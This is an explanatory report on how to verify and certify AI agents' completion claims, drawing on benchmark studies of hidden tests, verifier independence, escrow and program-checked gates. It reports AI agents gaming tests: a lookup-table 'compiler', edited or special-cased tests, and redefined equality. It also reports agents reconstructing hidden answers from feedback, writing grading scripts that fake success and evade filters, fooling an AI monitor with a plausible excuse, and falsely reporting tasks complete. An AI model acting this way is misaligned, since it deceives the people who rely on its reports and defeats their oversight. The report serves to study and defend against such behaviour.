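A verifier who compares P with S checks the second statement and assumes the first. If S never mentions card charges, a program can pass every test derived from S while customers still pay twice. Human approval may not close the requirement gap either, because an owner who hasn't thought about card charges may approve the same faulty specification. Sion and April claim only that their method makes the requirement and model gaps explicit and assigns someone to address them.

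### Tests that agents pass without doing the job

A worker can read or run the visible tests while it works. Hidden tests come from the same specification, but the worker never sees them. The difference between the two results is the evaluation gap:

evaluation gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests

Sion and April count a program as passing only if it passes every test in the set. For example, if an agent delivered 100 programs, and 96 passed all the visible tests but only 71 passed all the hidden ones, the gap would be 25 percentage points. At least 25 of those 96 programs must have failed a hidden test, so a certifier who relied on the visible tests would make a false close on at least 26 percent of them.

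*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar gap on 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a program that reads a common data format to an operating-system kernel. Its percentages are not directly comparable with those above because they are shares of individual tests passed by each program. Each visible test covered one feature, while the hidden tests combined features. In a database task, the visible tests separately checked joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a hidden test could require all three in one query. The specification called for such combinations, and a reference program for each task passed both sets of tests.

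The agents passed nearly all the visible tests whichever model they used, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. One database passed 100 percent of the visible tests and 35 percent of the hidden ones. The agent that built it had written separate code for each feature, and the grouping code could not find columns that the joining code had added.

In the most blatant case, an agent asked to build a C compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up the answers in that table, passing 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search program that chose among its attempts selected the table because its visible score was higher. A submitter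 who asks for several attempts and keeps the one with the best visible score takes the same risk.

The worst gaps were in the biggest projects. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks with under 10,000 lines of reference code and 100 points among those with over 25,000. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeded, grew by 27 or 28 points for each tenfold increase in code. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so it is a poor predictor of any one project's result. The tests used GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and other models from before May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones.

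Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which usually means raising a score without doing the job that the score is supposed to measure. Deliberate exploits were rare in the programs they inspected, so the label implies more intent than they found. Far more failures came from features that did not work together or from neglected edge cases. A certifier who closed the task would be making a false close in either case.

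The gap persisted under human supervision. Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous supervision, and it passed 97.8 percent of their visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones. Almost all of the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. The tests used to develop the compiler had covered only valid programs. Acceptance criteria should therefore include what the finished program must refuse. In the payment example, that could be a repeated key with a different amount, once the submitter has answered the open question about it.

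*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the specification. The "one-off" tasks had one changed expected value, and the "conflicting" tasks had an added check that contradicted an existing one. Agents were told to follow the specification, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass meant that the agent had broken its instructions.

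In a set built from repairs to real software projects, GPT-5 still passed 76 percent of the one-off tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones. On single-function problems, it passed only 2.9 percent of the one-off tasks. Some agents edited the tests or wrote code that detected a particular test. Others redefined "equals" so that a value matched anything, or counted calls so that the same input gave a different output the second time.

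The latest results for this test suite cover only the single-function problems. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7 percent), compared with 5 of 180 for Opus 5.5 and 2 of 120 for Haiku 5.5. All of Sonnet's passes were on one-off tasks, and it passed 43 percent of them.

Adding the sentence "Do not special-case tests to make them pass" cut Sonnet's violations from 22 to 1 on the same 60 tasks. Sonnet still passed 28 of 30 ordinary tasks, compared with 29 before, so the sentence can be added to any list of limits on the method with little loss. But it may help less on bigger jobs. In the real-project tasks of Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5's 54 percent was measured under strict wording, and looser wording raised it only to 66 percent. Ghosh tested only one developer's models, and tested the wording only on Sonnet.

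Newer models won't necessarily solve the problem. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports that confirmed violations on five test suites generally rose from one model release to the next before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, though not steadily. The test set-ups differed in whether agents could access the network or a project's history, so some of the rise may reflect greater opportunity to commit violations. Zhao and colleagues, however, found smaller gaps in stronger models. The two findings are compatible if models that are better at programming build more complete systems but also find more ways around a test.

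An agent may be much less likely to break the rules when its criteria are clear and can all be met. Sion and April had Sonnet 5.5 build three small services from precise specifications, five times each, and all 15 programs passed every visible and hidden test. In Ghosh's experiment, the same model broke the rules on 43 percent of the tasks that had one impossible test. The two experiments' tasks were too different for a strict comparison, but the contrast is a good reason to check the criteria for contradictions before giving them to the agent.

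### What to show the worker

The main argument for showing the worker every criterion is that it can't aim for a condition it has never seen. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap on the database task fell from 35 to 9 points. But it grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and hardly changed on several others. They conclude that extra visible tests help an agent that can do the work but lacks the right signal.

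Zhong and colleagues found that hiding all the tests almost eliminated passes on the impossible tasks but also lowered performance on the ordinary ones. Read-only tests, which agents could run but not edit, restored that performance but did not stop agents from writing code that recognised particular tests.

Hidden tests can also unfairly fail work that meets every stated requirement. In a pilot by Sion and April with 20 small tasks, only one program failed the hidden tests, and it failed on a negative number, a case the specification didn't cover.

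The best compromise is to show the worker every criterion and withhold some of the test cases. In the payment example, the worker knows that a customer who logs in again must not pay twice, but it doesn't know which amounts and sequences of events the verifier will try. Each hidden test should check a criterion on the approved list. A test that checks anything else adds a requirement, which the submitter must approve first.

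Hidden tests lose their value if the feedback is too detailed. During the development of *EdgeBench* (2026), a test suite for long tasks, an agent that received detailed error values after each submission used them to reconstruct the hidden answers. Sion and April therefore give the worker only a counterexample, consisting of the input, the observed behaviour and the guarantee it violates. They withhold the test's code and any suggested fix, and in their experiment they limited the exchange to three rounds. The worker could still special-case that one input, so the verifier should repeat the check with different values.

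All this takes effort, and for a small, easily reversed change with precise criteria, read-only tests are probably enough. Hidden tests are more valuable for large systems and whenever someone uses test scores to choose among several attempts.

### When a criterion proves wrong midway

Suppose the worker discovers that the shop's payment provider deletes every key after 24 hours, so the provider cannot recognise a retry the next day. The worker should stop work on the affected criterion, report the problem with an example, and leave the criterion and its tests as they are. The task should move to a state such as Bernstein's BLOCKED instead of being reported complete. The submitter then decides whether to amend the criterion, drop it or insist on it, and records the old text, the new text, the reason and the date. After an amendment, the verifier repeats every check that the change could affect,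 including those that already passed.

This works only if the worker knows that stopping is acceptable. Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a faulty task for a person, which ended the run at once. This option cut GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting real-project tasks from 54 to 9 percent, and that of OpenAI's older model o3 from 49 to 12 percent, with relatively little loss on ordinary tasks. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

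A worker that changes the criteria itself can sound reasonable. In one of the impossible tasks, Opus 4.1 had to replace outdated setting names in a program's database connection, but an altered test expected an outdated name to take priority. The agent made the program prefer the outdated name and described this as "backward compatibility". An AI monitor looking for cheating accepted the explanation.

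Workers are sometimes right to object, though. In Sion and April's experiment, the agent could reject a counterexample that contradicted the specification. One agent correctly replied that the tests had failed only because the testing program had called them without their arguments, and it left its code unchanged. The same defect accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that the researchers counted as invalid. Requiring workers to satisfy every failing test would have pushed this agent to change correct code. Disputes should instead go to the person who approved the criteria, along with the failing test and the worker's evidence.

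## Deciding who may close the task

Once the submitter has set the criteria and the worker reports that it is finished, someone or something has to decide whether the result meets those criteria. For the payment repair, that could be the coding agent itself, the shop owner, another person such as an experienced programmer, a reviewer agent (a separate AI agent that judges the worker's result), a program that runs the tests, or a third party that the owner pays.

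| Certifier | What it knows | What it can miss | What it costs | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | How it did the job | Cases it never considered, requirements it misread | Almost nothing | Cheap, reversible tasks |
| Submitter | What the result is for | Faults it lacks the time, skill or access to find, and errors in its own criteria | Its own time | Results it can try out, and matters of taste |
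| Another person | The field and its usual faults | The submitter's unstated purpose | Expert hours and a wait | Serious decisions that need judgment |
| Reviewer agent | The criteria and the files it may open | Errors it shares with the worker, facts outside the files | Computing time | Work too long for people to read |
| Program | The exact state of a file or database | Anything nobody wrote a check for | Effort to write, then very little per run | Structured results and repeated tasks |
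| Paid third party | The agreement and the evidence it receives | Whatever the agreement leaves out | A fee and a delay | Strangers who disagree about money |

The worker knows the most about how it did the job, but it chose what to test. In the experiment by Sion and April, the agent correctly tied each payment key to the user, but its tests never checked this. The researchers planted two faults that tied payment keys, or the markers used for paging through results, to a login session instead. The agent's tests missed them in all 10 trials, while a separate verifier caught them in 6. So even an honest worker that has done the job correctly may supply too little evidence to close it.

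Program checks are strongest where the result has a fixed structure, such as a database field, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026). A goal like making a document accurate also needs a person's judgment. Who wrote the program matters too. The developers of K2-Horizon, a family of open-source language models, had agents write practice programming tasks along with the scripts that graded them. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the agents often wrote scripts that signalled success without running any tests, and that they found ways around the filters the developers added to catch such scripts. If an agent writes the check for its own work, a passing result may be no better evidence than the agent's claim that it finished.

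### The submitter

The shop owner seems the natural person to certify the repair because she asked for it and knows what it is for. That knowledge is hard to replace. For example, the sample contract for the document service includes the question of whether an administrator may read everyone's documents, but none of the agents that Sion and April tested raised that question when working from the specification. Someone who runs such a service is more likely to think of it.

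But the owner may be unable to check the repair. She can press "Pay" twice and look at her card statement, but she probably can't block a server's reply at the right moment, and she may not have permission to open the database. If she hands out fifty tasks a day, she may also approve results without inspecting them, a risk that both Dotta and Tomašev and colleagues point out.

A submitter that is itself an agent may see even less. In the delegation runs that the K2-Horizon developers collected, a parent agent could give one piece of work to a child agent. The parent's record contained the request and the child's report, but the details of the child's work were in a separate record. A parent that closes a task based only on the child's report is relying on a completion claim, however detailed the report is.

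Wrong criteria are hardest for the submitter to catch. An owner who forgot about card charges when she approved the list will probably forget them again when she checks the result. It helps if another person reads the list before work starts, and if the owner also tries the finished service as a customer would. If she finds a fault that no criterion covers, she should amend the list. Recording the fault as a failure would be unfair to the worker, who delivered what she asked for.

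The owner can keep the authority to close the task and let someone else check the work. Sion and April propose that the verifier report each requirement as verified, partially verified, violated or not verified, with the evidence and without an overall score. A person then decides. That person needs the details because verifiers make mistakes. If every failed test had blocked release, the most thorough verifier in their experiment would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. It would still have done so in 8 runs without the defect in the testing program that one worker had pointed out.

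An owner who sees that the worker disputes a test can ask why, even if she can't read code. If she can't judge the answer, she should name a qualified person as certifier. Otherwise she may end up in what Tomašev and colleagues, borrowing a term, call a "moral crumple zone", where a person is there to take the blame for a result they have no real control over.

### Three kinds of independence

A certifier that didn't do the work can still depend on the worker. IEEE Standard 1012, an engineering standard for verification, therefore distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. Sion and April adapt these categories to agents, with incentive independence as the counterpart of financial independence.

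Technical independence means the verifier does not share the worker's conversation, reasoning or tests. It can also mean using a different model. Managerial independence means the worker's own control program does not start, configure or stop the verifier. Incentive independence means the verifier's goal is not tied to the worker's success. A verifier that is rewarded whenever a task closes has the same incentive as the worker to approve it.

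Suppose the agent that repaired the payment service starts a subagent, asks it to review the change, and reports that the change has passed independent review.

The subagent may have some technical independence because it starts with an empty conversation, but the worker writes its instructions. If the worker tells it to "confirm that each key works once per session", the subagent inherits the worker's misunderstanding. It has a chance of noticing the error if the instructions contain only the approved criteria and the location of the code.

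Starting the verifier with an empty conversation seems to help, even when it runs on the same model as the worker. Sion and April planted 46 faults in three small services. On average, the worker's own tests detected 85.1 percent of them, and a separate verifier running the same model detected 95.4 percent. A verifier running another company's model did no better than the worker's tests, but the experiment compared only Claude Sonnet 5.5 with GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 may have been weaker at this job. In all these trials, the researchers' program started the verifier and gave it the specification, so the results only weakly support using a reviewer whose instructions come from the worker.

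The subagent has no managerial independence. The worker decides whether to start it, what to show it and when to stop it, and can discard a rejection and ask again. If a reviewer wrongly approves a faulty change with probability p, and n attempts are independent of one another, the chance of getting at least one approval is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 20 percent and there are five attempts, the chance is 67 percent. One model's reviews of the same change will often agree, which lowers the chance, but never below 20 percent.

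The subagent's incentive independence depends on how its developers train and score it. If they reward the worker and subagent together when the task closes, the subagent gains from approving. It would be more independent if its score depended on whether its verdicts later proved right.

The task system should start the reviewer after the worker reports completion, give it the approved criteria and the result, and keep every verdict, including rejections. The worker can still use its own subagent to look for mistakes before it reports, but it shouldn't be able to count that subagent's approval as the verification.

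### Why the verifier should not repair the work

Sion and April forbid a verifier from correcting the faults it finds. Correcting them on the spot looks efficient, but a verifier that repairs the program becomes a second builder, with a builder's incentives. Suppose the verifier finds that a customer who logs in again can pay twice. If it adds a crude rule against second payments of the same amount, its test passes and it closes the task, even though customers can no longer buy two identical tickets and no one else has checked the rule.

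The broken tests in the experiment are another reason not to let the verifier edit the work. A worker could object to a broken test, but a verifier with permission to edit might have changed correct code to satisfy its own test. The verifier's repairs can also hide the worker's mistake from the record, so the submitter learns less about whether to hire that worker again.

When the verifier may not edit the result, correcting even a misspelled word can take another round between worker and verifier. A sensible exception is to let the verifier make the correction, treat the verifier as a worker from then on, and have someone else certify the new version. Ordinarily, giving the verifier read-only access to the result is more reliable than telling it not to edit.

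### How software stops authors approving their own work

An instruction such as Lethean's, which tells the worker not to verify its own task, depends on the worker obeying. Software can instead enforce the rule by refusing the worker's approval. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with such a rule for documents rather than tasks. The system stores the material that a company's agents consult, such as a refund policy, and agents can read only published versions.

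Suppose Maya writes a new version of the refund policy. In the system's governed mode, it starts as a draft. To find out who is responsible for it, the system looks for an assignment to that document, then to its folder, then to its tags, and finally to the whole collection. People with the role of Viewer can read, Editors can also edit, and Reviewers can approve as well. Maya is a Reviewer for the folder, but when she tries to publish her draft, the system compares her identity with that of the author and refuses. If α(v) is the author of version v, the rule is

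approver of v ≠ α(v)

Omar, another Reviewer, can publish the document. The check runs in the API, the interface through which programs change a document's status, so a faulty or altered program on Maya's computer can't skip it. The system also records the approval in a history where each entry contains a code calculated from the entries before it, so altering an entry later breaks the chain of codes.

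The protection is weaker than the formula suggests. By default, the system runs in ungoverned mode and approves new documents automatically. Sulpovar and colleagues also leave impersonation outside the system's scope, so an agent that controlled two accounts could write with one and approve with the other. And the rule applies to each version separately. If Omar corrects a comma in Maya's draft, he becomes the author of the new version, and Maya may approve it even though she wrote almost all of it. A task system should therefore bar everyone who contributed to the result from closing the task, not just the latest editor.

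An approval should also expire when the work changes. In *The Review Gate*, Field Notes Studio, which is run by AI agents, describes its task system. A task can't be marked done until someone other than the worker approves it, and any change to the requirements, the attached result, the assigned worker or the deadline cancels earlier approvals. Without this rule, a worker could get approval for an empty task and attach the result afterwards. The studio publishes no figures on how well its system works.

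Software can also control what each role sees. Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, describes a writing system in which one agent drafts a text, another compares it with the sources, and a critic judges the argument without access to the sources. Access rights enforce this division, so the critic can't look up a source even if asked to. Over 474 small tasks, the agent that checked sources classed 52 percent of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated, but this doesn't show how often it was right. A completed task cost an average of $0.29, so separate roles can be cheap. Waites presents these figures as observations, not as results of a controlled experiment.

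### Holding payment until a certifier accepts

When a task is done for pay, the payer and the worker both have a reason to dispute whether it is complete. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for paid jobs on the Ethereum blockchain. A client (the submitter) creates a job and names an evaluator (the certifier) and a deadline. After the client and the provider (the worker) agree on a price, the client pays it into a smart contract. The provider then submits a reference to the finished work. From that point, only the evaluator can accept the work, which releases the payment, or reject it, which refunds the client. If the evaluator does neither before the deadline, anyone can trigger the refund.

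ERC-8183 holds payment until a named evaluator accepts the work, so a provider can't release it merely by claiming to be done. But the contract checks who approved the work, not whether the work is good, and the evaluator doesn't have to give a reason. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about escrow generally. To protect the worker, it adds the requirement that good work have a route to acceptance within a reasonable time and cost. None of the 12 systems and standards it examined fully met that requirement or fully guarded against accepting bad work. Under ERC-8183, a provider whose evaluator refuses to act has no other way to get paid.

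The draft standard lets the client be the evaluator, which saves a fee. But the client can then receive good work, reject it and get the money back, and the draft has no procedure for disputes. A client paying for a stranger's work is therefore a poor choice as its only certifier, even if she has the skill to judge it. In the forum discussion of *ERC-8183*, a developer with experience of such systems argues that most jobs need no neutral third party and that the client should be the default evaluator. This may be true for small jobs and for regular customers, who would lose a useful worker by cheating.

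Hiring a third party doesn't guarantee independent incentives either. The sample code from Crapis and colleagues pays the evaluator only if it accepts the work. With a 5 percent fee on a $100 job, the evaluator would earn $5 for accepting and nothing for rejecting. The code also doesn't check that the evaluator and provider are different accounts, so a careless client could name the provider as its own evaluator. One developer of an evaluation service reports in the *ERC-8183* discussion that the service has switched to a fixed fee per evaluation for small jobs. That would remove the bias if the evaluator also receives the fee when it rejects the work.

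An evaluator may also be unable to tell whether the work is good. Participants in the *ERC-8183* discussion describe a job in which the evaluator accepted the work even though its confidence was "insufficient". The draft gives evaluators no way to abstain. The operator of a similar system says in the same discussion that reliable evaluation of research and creative work took many attempts to build. A better protocol would let the evaluator pass a job it can't judge to a person while the money stays in the contract.

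*Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes insuring against some of the remaining risk. An evaluator still decides whether to release the worker's fee, but an underwriter also assesses the job before the worker receives any of the client's money to spend. In the paper's example, the underwriter charges a premium of $0.20 and requires $1 of collateral from the worker. If the worker refuses, the job goes ahead only if the client agrees to bear the full risk. Someone still has to recognise a bad result before the insurance can compensate the client.

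### When the worker delegates part of the job

Suppose the shop's agent, A, hires B to repair the payment service, and B hires C to change the database. As C's submitter, B should certify C's part, while A or the owner certifies the whole repair. But B has a stake in both decisions because it gets paid when A accepts the repair, so it gains from approving C's work even if it is faulty, unless A is likely to notice.

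A has to rely on B's signed statement about C's work, and B might not want to reveal who C is. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, B states that C's part is complete, with a quality score of 0.87. They suggest that a trusted third party certify B's checking process. But the score means little unless A knows which tests produced it. A should ask for the criteria B gave C and the evidence that each was met, even if B withholds C's name.

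*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a design in which the organisation running each agent signs a code calculated from the exact output. A linked record holds the evidence that each delegation was authorised. With these records, A can establish who released the database change and whether B's organisation authorised C's organisation to take part. The records don't show that the change works, and the paper acknowledges that a signature cannot prove an output harmless.

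C's part is easier to check if the job is divided carefully. In *MS-Eval* (2026), a coordinating agent is instructed to delegate only when the helper will produce something that others can verify independently, and to state acceptance criteria. Tomašev and colleagues go further and would keep splitting a task until someone can check each piece. But pieces that pass separately can fail together, as the hidden tests of combined features showed. A therefore needs to test the whole service by sending a payment through it, dropping the reply and retrying, whatever B has signed about C.

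If A can't do that, it can at least settle who pays for a failure. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything further down or stop and ask the human for new authority. B's acceptance of responsibility only helps if B can pay, and customers could still be charged twice in the meantime.

### When the worker may close its own task

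Separate certification can cost more than the mistakes it prevents. Tomašev and colleagues would exempt short, predictable tasks of low importance from their procedure for this reason. A rough calculation shows where the line falls. Let p be the chance that a completion claim is false, d the share of false claims that a check detects, L the loss from a false close, and k the cost of the check. Leaving aside good work that the check wrongly rejects, the check pays for itself if

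p × d × L > k

This example assumes that p is 7 percent, the rate that Advani's customer-service data imply, and that the check detects 80 percent of false claims. If the possible error is a misnamed file that costs $2 to fix, the check saves 11 cents on average, so a 30-cent check isn't worthwhile. If the possible error is a faulty payment repair that would cost $5,000, the same check saves $280 on average.

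An owner who no longer has to approve file names also has more time to review payments. The usual objection is that small errors add up, especially when other tasks build on them, so L has to include that later damage. A wrong file name that breaks the monthly accounts costs more than $2. Random audits of closed tasks can reveal when the estimates of p and L are too low.

The submitter should decide before the work starts which tasks the worker may close. A worker that could declare its own task unimportant could exempt itself from checking. Tomašev and colleagues also want mandatory checks for some kinds of work, such as handling financial transactions and health data, because agents that compete on speed and price have a reason to skip the checks.

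The assignments below follow from these arguments. They are a starting point rather than a tested rule.

| Cost of an error | Reversible? | Easy to check? | Who should close the task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | Yes | The worker, or a program if the check already exists | Renaming files in a project |
| Low | Yes | No | The worker, with the result marked as unchecked | Drafting notes for a meeting |
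| Low | No | Yes | A program, before the action takes effect | Sending a standard reminder |
| Low | No | No | The submitter, before the action takes effect | Sending a personal reply to a customer |
| High | Yes | Yes | A program whose checks the worker did not write | Changing a payment service on a test system |
| High | Yes | No | A qualified person, with evidence from a reviewer agent | Introducing a pricing plan that the shop can withdraw |
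| High | No | Yes | A person with authority, after a program has checked the details | Making a large bank transfer |
| High | No | No | A qualified person independent of the worker, after splitting the task where possible | Publishing a safety assessment |

If the submitter and worker are strangers and money depends on the decision, a third party should replace the submitter in these rows, and its fee should be the same whether it accepts or rejects the work. If no one can judge the result of a costly, irreversible task, the submitter shouldn't delegate it in that form.

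A task can also move from one row to another. The payment repair is reversible while it runs on a test system, but once the shop installs it, an error can charge real customers twice. Refunds return the money but don't undo an overdraft or bring back a lost customer. The owner should treat the repair and its installation as two tasks, and let a program close only the repair.

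## Checking the result by program

A program that closes the payment repair needs to read the database itself. It checks the approved acceptance criteria, each written as a condition that a program can evaluate. When the worker finishes, it submits a completion claim with references to its evidence, such as the code version's identifier and the location of the test output. The checking program uses those references only to find the work. It installs that version on a test system, runs the retry tests and counts the database records itself. It closes the task only if every condition holds.

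Like any verifier, the program should have read-only access to the work. It has to send payments, however, so it may write to a disposable test database. The procedure is also *fail-closed*, meaning that missing or unclear evidence leaves the task open. Scripts easily break this rule by accident. For example, a script that reports success when it finds no errors in a log will also pass a run that never wrote a log.

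### What the worker's record contains

Bernstein, the task system whose janitor program checks finished work, used to accept completion claims as free text. Bernstein's *Worker completion contracts* describes a structured replacement. Its sample record reports a change to how a program renews login tokens.

| Field | Sample value | Required? | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `summary` | "Added JWT refresh-token rotation and tests." | Yes | Only the worker's word |
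| `files_changed` | `src/auth/jwt.py` and `tests/test_jwt.py` | No | Only the worker's word, until a program compares the list with the version history |
| `verification` | The command `pytest tests/test_jwt.py`, with exit code 0 | No | Only the worker's word, until another program reruns the command |
| `receipt_ref` | `lineage:task-9f3a` | No | The worker supplies the reference, and the record behind it is independent evidence only if the worker could not write it |

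An exit code is the number a program returns when it ends, and 0 normally means success. The name `verification` is misleading because the worker runs the command and enters the result itself, so it can enter 0 without running the tests.

Bernstein's server checks the record's format. If the record has unknown fields, a missing summary or malformed text, the server rejects it and marks the task as failed. But it accepts a false record in the correct format, and it still accepts ordinary prose for compatibility. The record is mostly useful because it gives a checking program a command to rerun and a list of files to compare.

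A worker that can't finish a task may submit a refusal, but must give one of four reasons: the task needs a person's decision, is too vague, is too large, or is blocked by something else. The worker must include a question if the task is too vague, or a proposed split if it is too large. This gives the worker an alternative to falsely claiming that the task is done, like the option to flag a faulty task in the experiments by Zhong and colleagues.

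### Five ways to accept a completion claim

*When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026) compares a program's observations with four other ways of deciding that a task is complete. It uses Onedata, a live service that presents storage at independently run sites as one system. Changes take time to spread between sites, so a request to copy a file can succeed before the file arrives.

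Each agent had one of two tasks. In the placement task, it had to copy a file to a named site and confirm that it had arrived. In the deletion task, it had to remove a file from every site and confirm that it was gone. The researchers set the conditions for success before the runs. A placement succeeded if the number of bytes at the target site equalled the file's expected size, and a deletion succeeded if the file's path no longer existed and no site still held any of its data. The deadline was 30 seconds.

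A separate program read the service's state every three seconds. It returned "fulfilled" if any reading up to the deadline met the condition, "violated" if the readings were usable but none met it, and "not determined" if it couldn't read enough to decide. The agent never saw these readings.

The researchers tested seven models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-4.7-Flash, GLM-5.2-FP8, Qwen3-Coder-30B, gemma-4-31B and Llama-3.3-70B. Each model ran eight times per condition, for a total of 56 trials per condition. They also repeated the placement task with a 35-second delay in the transfer, which made the deadline impossible to meet even though the calls succeeded and the service appeared healthy.

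They then applied five acceptance policies to the same records. The first accepts the task whenever the agent reports completion. The second accepts it unless a call fails or the service raises a health alarm. The third relies on an AI judge that reads the agent's actions and final answer but not the service. The fourth reads the service's state once, when the agent reports completion, and the fifth keeps reading it until the deadline.

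Under normal conditions, 33 of the 56 placements met the condition in time and 23 missed it. Agents reported 21 of the 23 misses as complete. They also made no completion report in 9 of the 33 successful trials, so the self-report policy accepted 24 correct claims and 21 false ones:

21 ÷ (24 + 21) = 47 percent of accepted claims were false

This is far higher than the 7 percent implied by Advani's customer-service data. Agents missed the condition in 41 percent of these trials and reported 91 percent of the misses as successes.

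The strict deadline explains part of the figure. In five of the 21 false reports, the file did arrive, but after 30 seconds. A submitter who didn't mind the delay would call those reports correct, which leaves 16 false claims out of 45, or 36 percent. (A second count in the paper finds four late arrivals, which would make it 38 percent.)

In 20 of the 21 cases, the agent had read something back from the service before reporting. Six agents saw nothing at the target and reported success anyway. Five treated the successful submission of the transfer job as proof that the data had arrived, and four read the total size of the parent directory, which was above zero because of other files. An instruction to "check your work" would therefore have changed little, since all but one of the agents had already made some kind of check.

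| Policy | Successes accepted (of 33) | Misses accepted (of 23) | False share of accepted claims | Delayed placements accepted (of 56, all missed) | Missed deletions accepted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's report | 24 | 21 | 47% | 37 | 12 |
| No failed call or alarm | 32 | 14 | 30% | 47 | 11 |
| AI judge reading the record | 13 | 0 | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| One reading at report time | 33 | 1 | 3% | 0 | 9 |
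| Readings until the deadline | 33 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The researchers used the policy in the last row as the standard for the others, so its values are zero by definition and don't prove that the program is infallible.

Health monitoring did worst under the delay, when it accepted 47 of 56 tasks that could not have succeeded. It is good at detecting a broken service, but this service was only slow. The AI judge made almost no false acceptances, but it rejected 20 of the 33 successful placements and all 40 successful deletions.

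A single reading by a program was wrong in one of 56 placement trials, but for deletion it accepted 9 of the 16 misses. One qualifying observation before the deadline is enough for a "fulfilled" verdict, so these nine readings presumably came after the deadline or covered less than the full condition. A submitter can't assume that a check that works for one kind of task will work for its opposite.

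Telling agents the exact condition helps them finish the task. In a separate comparison, Orzechowski and colleagues gave one group of agents the target, the condition, the deadline and an instruction to keep checking. Misses fell from 23 to 8 of 56, and the agents no longer copied files to the wrong target. But they still reported six of their eight misses as complete. At least 11 percent of their completion claims were therefore false, because they had only 48 successes to report.

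### Closing the task only on the program's verdict

In a second set of runs, Orzechowski and colleagues let the program's verdict determine whether a task counted as complete. The system released an agent's report only if the verdict was "fulfilled". If it was not, the system tried to recover, using a remedy that depended on where the fault seemed to lie.

Some agents, for example, gave a site's human-readable name where the service needed an internal identifier. The service accepted the call but moved no files, so the system restarted the agent with the correct identifier. If the agent had made a valid request in time but the file hadn't arrived, the system waited and checked again. If it found both faults, it did both. If there was too little evidence to decide, it escalated the task and checked once more. Recovery stopped after three cycles or 120 seconds, and the system kept the record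 of the first miss even if a later attempt succeeded.

All 56 placements under normal conditions ended in verified completion, 29 of them after a failed first attempt. With the added delay, every first attempt missed the deadline, but 53 tasks then reached verified completion and three were reported as unverified. Later readings contradicted none of the 109 accepted placements, although the 95 percent confidence interval allows an error rate of up to 3.4 percent. All 50 deletion trials also ended in verified completion. Six others stopped before the agent began because the setup had not produced the two copies that the agent was supposed to delete.

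These completion rates overstate the gate's effect on the agents' skill. The system also allowed more time and sometimes gave the agent the right target, so some of the improvement came from help that the first set of agents never had. The narrower result that bears on certification is that the gate kept unresolved tasks visibly unresolved, whereas agents' false reports went through without it.

Choosing the remedy by cause also mattered. A system that always waited could have completed at most 40 of the 56 normal placements, since waiting can't produce a request that the agent never made. A system that always restarted the agent would have restarted it needlessly in 13 normal and 39 delayed trials. The diagnosis was sometimes doubtful. For 39 misses without the added delay, a researcher who judged the cause without seeing the system's diagnosis agreed with it in 28. A wrong diagnosis can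 waste time, but it can't close the task, because the program checks the condition again.

The gate raised charges by 5 to 17 percent for the two models whose bills the researchers could compare. For Sonnet 5 under normal conditions, the increase was about 3.3 cents a task. If 47 percent of claims are false and the check catches them all, then under the earlier cost rule the gate breaks even when each false close would cost about 7 cents. The program made about 32 readings in a normal placement and used a third of one processor core with 100 tasks open at once.

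That sum leaves out the work of writing the condition and the cost of running the storage service. A submitter can spread the work of writing it over many tasks only if the tasks are similar, as these were. A language model given a fixed prompt correctly reconstructed the condition for all 112 placement and deletion goals, but the goals followed two templates, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would handle requests that people write freely.

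### A gate that checks records

Some results can't be checked by reading a single number, such as an agent's recommendation of one supplier out of several. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a gate for such work that checks a set of linked records. One record states the objective and the success criteria. To report completion, the worker must produce a claim record with the state it claims to have reached, the person or agent responsible, and any unresolved questions. An evidence record lists the supporting references, their quality, and what is missing.

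A read-only verifier then tests eleven conditions, written φ₁ to φ₁₁, and accepts the claim c only if all of them hold:

Accept(c) = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φ₁₁

The symbol ∧ means "and". The conditions include a claim of full completion, sufficient evidence, a clear owner, up-to-date criteria, no unresolved obstacle and no veto. If the verifier never ran, or the claim record is missing, the task stays open. The worker is not allowed to add the claim record after the answer has been sent, because an auditor could not tell what information the verifier had.

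The verifier returns one of four outcomes. "Success" means it accepts the claim. "Blocked" means the task is not acceptable yet but someone can still repair it, while "failed" means the current attempt can't safely continue. "Skipped" means the check ran without releasing the claim and the system hasn't yet decided what to do next. Recording "skipped" separately keeps these cases from being lost as missing data.

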